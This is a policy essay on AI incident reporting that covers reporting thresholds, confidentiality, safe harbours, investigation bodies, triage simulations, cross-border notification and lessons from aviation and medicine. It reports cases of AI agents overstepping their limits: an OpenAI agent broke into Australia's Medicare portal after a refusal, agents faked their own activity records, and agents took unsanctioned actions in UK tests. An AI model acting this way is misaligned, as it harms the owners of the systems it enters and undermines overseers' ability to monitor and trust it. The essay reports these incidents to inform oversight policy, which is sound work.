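Companies object that reporting is a burden, and US cybersecurity rules show that it can be. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 reporting requirements at 22 federal agencies, some of them overlapping. Engineers who have to report the same incident several times have less time to fix the fault. But this is mainly an argument against requiring a separate form for each agency. California's experts point out that a company has to report only when something goes wrong, and that the paperwork can depend on how serious the incident is.

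A hybrid system seems the best of the three options, because reporting must be mandatory for serious incidents and the main objection to adding the other channels is administrative.

### Harm alone or near misses too

A duty to report only actual harm is easier to enforce than one that also covers potential harm, because officials can check whether somebody went to hospital, whereas a great many wrong answers "could have caused harm". The California expert report advises starting with a few tightly defined harms and widening the list later, because some reporting systems in other fields required too much reporting, which made the useful reports hard to find.

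However, a duty to report only harm leaves out near misses, which are much more common than accidents. GovAI recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, and of incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face break-in supports both recommendations, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack, and a law that covers only harm would not have required the company to report them to the government.

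Legislators could make reporting compulsory for a short list of near misses that are easy to recognise, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, and voluntary for the rest. Wei and Heim found that researchers generally agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

Whichever events a reporting law covers, its wording affects what companies report. When US rules on safety defects were vague, carmakers told investigators that faults had nothing to do with safety, and one carmaker later recalled cars for the same faults. Precise rules can also have loopholes. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, so companies did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

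### Confidential or public reports

Employees who report their own company may fear for their jobs. Anonymity protects them best, but investigators can't ask an anonymous person a follow-up question. Under confidential reporting, only a few trusted officials know the employee's name.

Companies want confidentiality for other reasons. A report may contain trade secrets, a customer's private conversation or instructions for exploiting an unfixed weakness. If a company expects all of this to be published, it will write a much less useful report.

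But secrecy can hide negligence. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to keep dangerous defects from the public. Regulators may also prefer secrecy if a long list of incidents would make them look bad. California's experts argue for public disclosure where possible, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology.

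The experts suggest that companies give sensitive details to the government, which could share anonymised findings with the industry. They also note that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. Protecting trade secrets therefore justifies withholding some technical details, but not the fact that an incident happened.

Anonymising the findings may not work well for the largest models, because so few companies make them that readers could often guess which one was involved. For serious incidents, it would be better to name the developer and withhold only the details that could help an attacker, expose a customer or reveal a real trade secret.

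### Penalties or a safe harbour for companies

A company may stay silent because its report could become evidence in a lawsuit. According to Wei and Heim, fear of liability is among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes safe harbours that protect developers from liability arising from taking part. GovAI wants governments to pilot such protections. India's planned incident database would carry no penalties.

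One argument against protecting companies that report harm is that an injured person may need the company's information to win compensation. Another is that a company has less reason to prevent harm if it can avoid the consequences by reporting it. Penalties also give companies a reason to report.

The law can resolve much of this conflict by protecting the report without protecting the conduct it describes. In the bleach case, the customer's lawyers could not use the developer's report in court, but she could still sue using her medical records and her own copy of the conversation. The regulator could still fine a developer that concealed the incident or lied about it. IAPS recommends penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that approved auditors could help detect it.

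A company might still wait until a journalist calls and then file a report to gain protection, so the safe harbour should depend on prompt reporting. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, leaving them little to report, so GovAI proposes specifying which data frontier developers must preserve.

### Who should investigate?

The developer has to start investigating at once, because only it can stop the model and save the records. It also understands its own systems best. But it may not want to find out that its managers ignored a warning. OpenAI's agreement with METR also showed how much a company can limit an outside inquiry by choosing the questions.

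Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency for significant incidents, modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board looks for the root causes of crashes and recommends changes but can't force anyone to adopt them. Wei and Heim think this lack of power makes companies more willing to take part. Dixon and Frase also suggest an AI equivalent of the flight recorder to capture technical data about the model and its surroundings during an incident. The recorder would have to be inaccessible to the model, since OpenAI's agents faked some of their own activity records.

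The main drawbacks are the cost and the difficulty of hiring experts. The California report cites an estimate that compulsory cyber-incident reporting in the US will cost the government billions of dollars over ten years, although the experts expect the benefits to be far larger. A system for frontier AI would cover many fewer companies, but the agency would have to compete with those companies for staff. A country could start small. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, suggests that the British government's technology department build the capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, beginning with the most urgent gap.

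GovAI's brief of September 2026 reserves independent investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Its seven recommendations are to:

1. require reports of near misses
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of the most serious cases
4. require more reliable ways to identify who is responsible for an agent
5. specify what data developers must preserve
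6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

The third recommendation depends on the two that follow it, because an investigator can do little without records or a suspect. After the Hugging Face break-in, the public did not know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the episode shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

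The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, would combine incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency power, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Regular audits could uncover bad practices before an accident, but they would not replace an investigation afterwards.

### More reports than an office can investigate

A country that adopts even half of these proposals may receive more reports than its officials can handle. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated this problem in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*. Two of the three work for the European Commission's research centre.

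Their simulated office receives reports from ordinary users, from organised public testing and from experts. Each report has a score for how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem (*a*, from 0 to 1) and another for the damage it could do (*d*). The office combines them into a priority:

$$p = \log(1 + a \times d)$$

The logarithm keeps extreme scores from dwarfing the others, but it never changes which of two reports ranks higher. The researchers set these values for the three sources:

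| Source | Reports per month | Average ease (*a*) | Damage scale | Typical effort to handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 | 0.71 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Public testing | 12 | 0.50 | 200 | 7.4 |
| Experts | 5 | 0.29 | 500 | 20 |

One study compared four policies for choosing which reports the office takes first: by order of arrival, at random, by highest priority, or by balancing priority with coverage of different types of risk, such as privacy, security and bias.

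A smaller, invented example shows what each policy can miss. An office has 20 days of investigators' time each week, and every week it receives:

| Subject | Source | Reports | Ease × damage | Days per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to make a model attack computer networks | Experts | 2 | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 8 |
| Biased answers | Public testing | 4 | 0.5 × 200 = 100 | 3 |
| Wrong advice | Users | 24 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 1 |

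Investigating everything would take 52 days. Twelve of the users' reports are about the same fault, a chatbot telling people they can't claim a benefit when they can.

- **Order of arrival:** the backlog grows by 32 days of work each week. After four weeks, a new report about a dangerous attack has to wait more than six weeks.
- **Random order:** the office has no backlog order to follow, but it may spend the week on minor complaints and miss both attacks.
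- **Highest priority:** the two attack reports and one bias report take 19 days. The office has one day left for users, so it ignores 23 of their 24 reports, and the same thing happens the next week.
- **Coverage of different risks:** the office could investigate one attack report, two bias reports and six users' reports. One attack has to wait. But if it picks the six at random, it has a 92% chance of including at least two about the benefit, which might be enough for someone to spot the pattern.

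The office could rank reports better by grouping similar ones first. Twelve reports with a score of 40 each add up to 480, which puts the benefit problem at the top of the list. Someone would have to skim every report, but not investigate each one.

In the simulation, the two policies that used priority scores were better at reducing high-impact risks, especially those that experts had identified. However, both could neglect widespread problems that ordinary users reported. Even the policy that covered different types of risk had this weakness, perhaps because experts' reports still ranked higher within each type. This neglect can get worse over time, because users who get no response stop reporting. The office then hears mostly from experts, and the users' problems seem to have gone away.

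The simulation can show how this could happen but can't predict how often it will. The researchers chose the settings by hand to resemble the findings of earlier studies. Multiplying average ease by the damage scale gives 71 for users and 143 for experts, so the experts' advantage is largely an assumption. The model also treats reports as independent, although one bad update could produce thousands in a day. And it gives each report a damage score, whereas a real official may see only a customer's complaint about a cleaning tip.

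Cebrian and colleagues also tested the policies on real data, which has a more realistic mix of problems. The data included more than a million ChatGPT conversations, over 150,000 of which contained risky material. But the conversations are not reports to a government, so they can't show whether people stop reporting when officials ignore them. A real office could find out by tracking reports from each group over time. It could also investigate a small random sample of low-priority reports to check what its scoring system misses.

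### Checking the repair and warning others

Most reporting rules cover in detail how a report reaches the government but barely cover what happens afterwards. Wei and Heim describe how, in established industries, investigators then find the cause, the organisation makes a change, and somebody monitors whether the change works. They consider this process immature in AI. The final recommendation in GovAI's list would require this process by law.

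For the bleach advice, the developer could give the office a repair plan with a deadline. After the deadline, an independent tester would put a set of test questions to the version that customers use. The office would close the case only if the model passed, and would repeat the test after the next major update because retraining can bring back an old fault.

The office would also send the test questions to other developers and ask for their results by a set date. It would not need to name the first developer or reveal how its model works. If the fault were a jailbreak that nobody could yet prevent, the warning would have to stay private, because publishing it would help attackers.

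Companies are unlikely to do all of this by themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share some information, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as limited to risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and biological weapons. The agreement would probably not cover bad cleaning advice. Wei and Heim also note that competition law may make companies wary of exchanging safety information. Legislators could remove this worry by stating what companies may share.

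The AI Incident Database argues that companies keep making the same mistakes because they have no shared record of past failures. A national office could keep one, but it would prevent repeated mistakes only if developers had to respond to the office's warnings. Otherwise, one developer may fix its model while a competitor's model keeps giving the same harmful advice.

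## How do incident reports cross borders?

A national reporting office can require reports only from companies subject to its country's laws, and the most capable models come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues note that other countries have to govern models made by companies they can neither license nor tax. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Kenya, the Kenyan government may never learn that the same thing happened in Brazil a month earlier.

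Fixes to a model often reach more countries than incident reports do. When a developer retrains a model, customers in every country can get the new version, but the developer can send a full report to EU regulators and nothing to Australian ones. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that this selective reporting is cheap, because a company can sell one model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only where the law requires it. Australians may therefore benefit from a complaint made in Europe without hearing about it. But retraining doesn't help if a model has already broken into an Australian computer system, as OpenAI's agents did in June 2026, because the system's owner still has to inspect and repair it.

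### The Medicare portal

During an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and it read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

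The notification was much less minor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November:

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the US) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs |
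| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, inform the national cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
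| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

OpenAI's notice arrived 12 weeks after the breach and about four weeks after the company had recorded it. The warning then took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. Services Australia had rated the incident "low" impact, which was reasonable given the data involved, but the rating covered only the damage to one portal. An agent that ignores a refusal from one government website may also ignore refusals from others. When the minister's office asked whether the AI Safety Institute knew, the agency's security chief replied that his team had concentrated on the cyber incident and could contact the institute the following week.

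Australia's own defences did not make up for the late notice. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

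Kwon apologised for the delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and that its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He promised that the company would now notify victims at once, even with partial information. OpenAI had just told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, and Kwon credited that speed to real-time monitoring of training. That is a large improvement, but it came in the week before the hearing, when another slow notice would have been especially embarrassing.

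By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more. A small developer could not afford a search on that scale, so its foreign victims would probably have to discover a breach themselves.

### Did any rule require earlier notice?

Existing rules on AI incidents probably did not require OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. The EU and California require reports only in grave cases, and those reports go to EU or Californian authorities, not to foreign victims. The voluntary US federal practices came only in October.

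At the time of the hearing, Australia had no compulsory reporting system for AI-related cyber incidents. The government was still considering one, and OpenAI said it would welcome it. Officials had told the minister on 18 September that the breach had no regulatory implications, but the government was examining whether the hack had broken Australian law. Even if it had, a law against breaking into a computer does not necessarily require the intruder to report the breach.

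Copying another country's reporting deadline would have helped only partly. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have required it to notify Australia by 27 August, ten weeks after the breach. A 24-hour deadline would have required notice by 13 August, eight weeks after the breach. To have breaches discovered sooner, Australia would have to require developers to monitor their agents, but it has little leverage over a test that runs on computers in the US. It can more easily improve how it receives reports, by giving developers a contact point with staff on duty and a list of officials whom those staff must inform.

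### What international bodies collect

Several international arrangements deal with AI incidents or the safety of advanced models, but none would have obliged OpenAI to warn Australia:

| Arrangement | Who sends what to whom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incidents monitor | The OECD collects news reports, and nobody has to file anything | No |
| OECD reporting framework | Governments and organisations can use its 29 criteria for their own incident records | No |
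| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government institutes work together on testing and measurement | No |
| US-China incident channel | Each government is meant to alert the other to serious incidents | A political agreement without a published procedure |

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, supplied the common vocabulary. Its 2024 definition of an AI incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

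- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

This is broader than the EU's definition of a serious incident because it includes mild injuries, but it is debatable whether anyone in the Medicare case suffered any of these harms.

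The monitor searches reputable media, so it can show what kinds of failure are in the news around the world. The number of failures it records has risen sharply since January 2025, though journalists' growing interest in AI may explain part of the increase. The monitor can't warn a government about an event that no journalist knows about. It had no news of the Medicare breach to collect until Albanese spoke to the press on 24 September.

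The OECD's 2025 reporting framework uses the same definition and covers much more detail than a news article usually does. The OECD intends it as a global benchmark, but it helps only if national offices adopt it and share their records. Under the G7 countries' Hiroshima framework, developers can explain how they respond to incidents in general, but a foreign government would not learn from their answers that an agent has entered its servers.

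The safety institutes seem better placed to exchange warnings, because they employ people who test models. Their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 account in which the UK's AI Security Institute described 19 events, across ten test runs, where agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Other institutes planning similar tests would want to know about these events first. But an institute can learn of incidents late. Australia's heard about the Medicare breach from its own government nine days after OpenAI's email. Schwab and colleagues also found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the 20 jurisdictions they studied had power to act on their findings.

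No developer is publicly known to have changed a model because of any of these arrangements. This is only weak evidence that they have no influence, since developers rarely explain what led to a change. A stronger reason to doubt their influence is that most were not built to send a developer the details of a particular failure. OpenAI's new monitoring followed its own review and anger from the governments it had affected.

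### One incident, three records

Countries could learn more from each other if their incident records matched. Three templates show why this is difficult: the European Commission's form for serious incidents, the OECD framework, and the components proposed in Dixon and Frase's paper for CSET. The CSET proposal, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. All three require an account of what happened, which system was involved and whom it affected, but each applies to a different set of events.

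Suppose a developer updates its model on 1 March. A health app built on the model then starts telling parents to give their children twice the correct dose of a medicine. On 3 March a mother in Canada notices the mistake in time. On 5 March a child in Japan is sick for an evening, and on 9 March a child in France needs intensive care. Three offices write up the case. The European office has heard from the developer, the office using the OECD framework from the app's maker, and the office using the CSET template from both.

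| Field | EU form | OECD framework | CSET template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of first event | 9 March | 5 March | 3 March |
| System | The model | The health app | The app and the model |
| Cause | The update of 1 March | The app's outdated dosage table | Not yet established |
| People affected | 1 | 2 | 3, including a near miss |

The recorded dates and totals differ because the EU counts serious harm, the OECD counts any injury, and CSET includes near misses. The recorded systems and causes differ because each office spoke to different companies, and a shared form alone would not solve that. Someone who combined the three records could easily count three incidents with six victims, when in fact one fault harmed two children and nearly harmed a third.

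The offices could avoid this without identical laws by giving the case a shared reference number, naming both the product and the exact model version, and recording separate dates for the first near miss, the first injury and the first serious injury. Each office could then apply its own threshold to the same facts. Sidhu and colleagues also think that several ways of classifying incidents can coexist, but that countries will eventually have to reconcile their definitions, because these determine who has a legal duty.

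### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House announcement refers to "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the one from China's State Council refers to "AI incidents". Neither announcement explains what counts as an incident.

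The channel's main purpose is to prevent misunderstandings. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a badly configured test, officials in Beijing could mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick message might stop them from retaliating. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described this aim on 10 November and said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

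Specialists disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government calls the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warnings, but it could overwhelm officials, as it could in a national system.

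Triolo points out that the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. The US federal government has so far only asked companies for such reports, so it could promise China a prompt warning and then not learn of an incident until the press reported it.

Existing hotlines between the US and China have a poor record. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. One military line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too slow for responding to software that can attack many computers in an hour. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow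 scope, modelled on an existing agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. Such meetings might make officials more likely to answer calls in a crisis, because they would already know each other.

They would also need the right people to call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single institution that combines technical expertise, authority over national security and access to top leaders. A warning could reach an engineer who cannot alert the president, or a diplomat who cannot judge whether it is serious. Australia had a milder version of this problem when staff who understood the portal's weakness did not think to tell the AI Safety Institute.

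As of 17 November, the two governments had not said who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later. China's account mentioned a promise to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Until the governments publish a procedure or describe an alert, outsiders cannot tell whether the channel works.

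### Lessons from aviation, nuclear accidents and disease

Aviation has had international notification rules for decades. When an airliner crashes, the country where it happened must notify the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft. Those countries can send representatives to join the investigation, so that people who know how the aircraft works can help examine the wreckage. In the Medicare case, the developer knew about the breach and the country where it happened did not. An AI version of these rules would therefore also have to require the developer's country to notify the victim's.

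Nuclear rules already work in that direction. Under a 1986 convention that followed the Chernobyl disaster, a country that has a nuclear accident must notify the countries its radiation could affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, without waiting for anyone there to be harmed. But a neighbouring country can also measure radiation itself, as Sweden did after Chernobyl, whereas an AI agent may leave few signs that its victim would recognise.

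The rules for disease outbreaks may suit AI best, because officials have to decide while the facts are still uncertain. Each country keeps a contact point that the World Health Organization can reach at any hour. When officials assess an outbreak, they answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Could it spread to other countries?
4. Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

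Two "yes" answers are enough to require a notice within 24 hours of the assessment. A similar test for AI could use three questions: is the event serious, is it unexpected, and could the same model cause it elsewhere? The Medicare breach was not very serious, but it was unexpected and the agent's behaviour could recur in any country, so it would have qualified despite its "low" impact rating.

### Objections from sovereignty and security

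All three systems depend on governments accepting duties to each other, and the United States, which has more leading developers than any other country, is reluctant to do so. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it (quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). A duty to warn another country is much narrower than control over what a company may build, but a warning can lead to foreign investigations and restrictions on an American product. A government that wants to protect its industry therefore has a reason to resist such a duty.

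Governments also have a security reason to keep incidents quiet, because a report may reveal to a rival what a secret model can do. Triolo thinks the US-China channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Victims may also want secrecy. While Australian officials were still investigating, the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. That might have protected the portal, but it would have delayed the warning to other governments with similar websites.

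Sending a short notice first and the details privately later would ease much of this conflict, as it would within a country. The notice could give only the date, the type of system, the countries affected and whether the danger continues. It might still embarrass a government by revealing that something had gone wrong, but it would give an attacker very little to use.

Schwab and colleagues cite Chatham House, a British think tank, which expects serious global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where countries can build on existing institutions. Simple incident notices may not have to wait for a crisis, since a small group of countries can start exchanging them without a global treaty. Australia, Japan and the EU, for example, could agree on a common form and appoint duty officers to forward each other's alerts. They could also require developers to report incidents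 that happen abroad as a condition of selling a model in their markets. A developer might leave one small market to avoid such a rule, but it would lose far more by leaving all three.

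## Does incident reporting make a technology safer?

Reporting systems have helped people find particular dangers, such as a vaccine that caused bowel blockages in some infants. Showing that they reduce total harm is much harder, because industries that start collecting reports usually change many other things at once. There is even less evidence for AI, partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether AI systems are becoming safer.

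### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1975 and handed it to NASA the following year because pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports and warns the FAA and others about hazards. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

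US airlines became far safer over the following decades. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that people attribute much of aviation's progress to shared incident databases. This is plausible but hard to prove. A joint government and industry team calculated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but the ASRS was already more than 20 years old by then, so its introduction cannot explain that fall. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also made airlines install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Training, engines and air traffic control also improved. The ASRS covered the whole country from the start, so there is no similar group of US airlines without it to compare against.

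NASA cautions that the number of reports its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives about a hazard does not show how common the hazard is. The best evidence that the ASRS improves safety is therefore the individual hazards that people fixed after someone reported them.

### The 1999 rotavirus vaccine withdrawal

A vaccine provides a clearer case. In August 1998, the US licensed RotaShield, which protected infants against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. During trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. There were too few cases to tell whether the vaccine was responsible.

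By early July 1999, the US vaccine database VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination. The manufacturer estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses. In an ordinary year, about 51 of every 100,000 infants went to hospital with the condition, so chance alone would produce this many cases in the week after a dose:

$$1{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{51}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{52} \approx 15$$

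The count was therefore no higher than expected by chance. Officials still took it seriously because doctors report only a fraction of cases to VAERS, most of these cases had begun within a week of a dose, and the trials had already suggested a possible link. In July, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

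The CDC then compared 429 infants who had developed the condition with about 1,760 who had not. The risk was roughly 22 times higher between 3 and 14 days after the first dose, which meant about one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants. VAERS could not have established this by itself, but it gave officials a reason to investigate. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each on more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk of this size.

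The withdrawal prevented further injuries from RotaShield, but it left the US without a rotavirus vaccine until 2006. Rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year in poorer countries, where a vaccine with the same small risk could have saved many lives. Even when a warning system works as intended, people can disagree about whether the response made them safer.

### Reporting in hospitals

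Hospitals have collected enormous numbers of incident reports, but with less evidence of improved safety. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as checking patients' records, and gave no strong evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 examined what reporting changed. Some hospitals had improved a procedure, but there was little evidence that patients did better or that managers dealt with the underlying causes of errors.

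Hospital reporting may still be useful, but Pham, Girard and Pronovost (2013) warn in *What to do With Healthcare Incident Reporting Systems* that such reports cannot measure safety. Staff report voluntarily, so a ward with few reports may be safe, or its nurses may be afraid to report. If a reporting campaign makes a hospital safer and also persuades staff to report more, the number of reports may rise while patients suffer less harm. Researchers need a separate measure, such as deaths or infections, but many things besides reporting affect those.

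The more convincing explanation for the poor results is that hospitals often do little with the reports. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025) cites an earlier study in which only 3% of processed reports included written advice on preventing a repeat. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2016) concludes that healthcare has built forms, databases and categories but neglected investigation: "we collect too much and do too little".

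*Opportunities for incident reporting* is a reply from researchers who had analysed over 50,000 primary care reports from England and Wales. They agree that simply collecting more reports won't solve the problem, but think that targeted reporting by particular professions can help. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) suggests focusing on what local staff can learn, because national and local systems are overwhelmed.

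People also report less when nothing is done with their reports. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a commentary based partly on work with more than 60,000 reports, describes staff who became disillusioned when they heard nothing back. Health Quality Ontario lists inadequate feedback among the common barriers to reporting, along with fear of blame and legal penalties. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) still describes under-reporting, lack of feedback and too little organisational learning.

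### Paying for software bugs

Bug bounties make the cost of reporting easier to compare with the result. In 2013, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the programmes for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Over about three years, each programme paid out less than $600,000, comparable to the cost of employing one member of a browser's security team. Paid reports accounted for about 28% of the vulnerabilities that Chrome's security notices listed as fixed, and about 24% of Firefox's.

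The study shows that bounties were a cheap way to find flaws, but it does not show that fewer people suffered attacks. Some finders might have reported the same flaws for free, or the companies' engineers might have found them a few months later. The benefit also depends on how many flaws remain. Fixing 500 flaws would make an attacker's work much harder if there were only 600, but would hardly matter if there were 50,000. Browser makers were also improving their automated testing and defences during the same period, so even a fall in attacks would not have proved that bounties worked.

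### When do reports lead to improvements?

These four fields suggest that reports are most useful when several conditions hold. Foundation models meet some of them.

| Condition | Example from an older field | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the failure | Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed | Likely for code that doesn't run, unlikely for flattery or slow harm |
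| Reporting is safe | NASA removes pilots' names | Mostly true for users, only partly for researchers and employees |
| Somebody investigates | The CDC ran a study after the first rotavirus reports | Depends on the developer, and few public offices can do it |
| Investigators know how widely people use the product | The vaccine's manufacturer estimated the number of doses | Developers have good records but publish little |
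| Somebody can fix or withdraw the product | Browser makers send an update to every user | True for models on a developer's servers, not for downloaded copies |
| Somebody can check the repair | Testers repeat the attack on the new version | Harder, because answers vary and retraining can bring a fault back |

A developer can change a foundation model for millions of users within a day, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update after complaints. A hospital that changes a procedure still has to persuade every doctor and nurse to follow it.

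The greatest weakness of incident reporting is that people often fail to notice the harm. When an infant goes to hospital with a blocked bowel, a doctor may ask about recent vaccines, but a man who loses his savings after bad financial advice from a chatbot may blame the market. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery spread quickly because it affected many users and produced funny screenshots. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* points out that many serious faults affect only a few people and would never make a popular post.

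The hospital evidence also casts doubt on measuring an AI reporting scheme by how many reports it collects. If investigators cannot deal with 1,000 reports, a new form that brings in 10,000 will probably not help.

### Why incident counts can't measure AI safety

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. That is a rise of 55%, and the annual count had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Both totals are rising sharply, but neither shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because a count of reports combines three things:

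$$\text{reports} = \text{use} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms reported}$$

Suppose that reports about a chatbot rise by half in a year while its use doubles. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million |
| Reports of harm | 200 | 300 |
| Reports per million conversations | 2.0 | 1.5 |

If people report 10% of harms in both years, the number of harms rises from 2,000 to 3,000, but the rate falls from 20 per million conversations to 15. The chatbot has become safer to use, although it harms more people in total. But if users get tired of filling in forms and report only 5% of harms in the second year, the 300 reports represent 6,000 harms, and the rate rises to 30 per million. If they report 7.5%, the rate stays at 20. Someone who saw only the reports could not tell which had happened.

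ChatGPT grew from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to 850 million by December, according to figures cited by Mengesha and colleagues. But dividing the 362 incidents by the number of ChatGPT users would be meaningless, since the database also covers driverless cars, facial recognition and many other systems.

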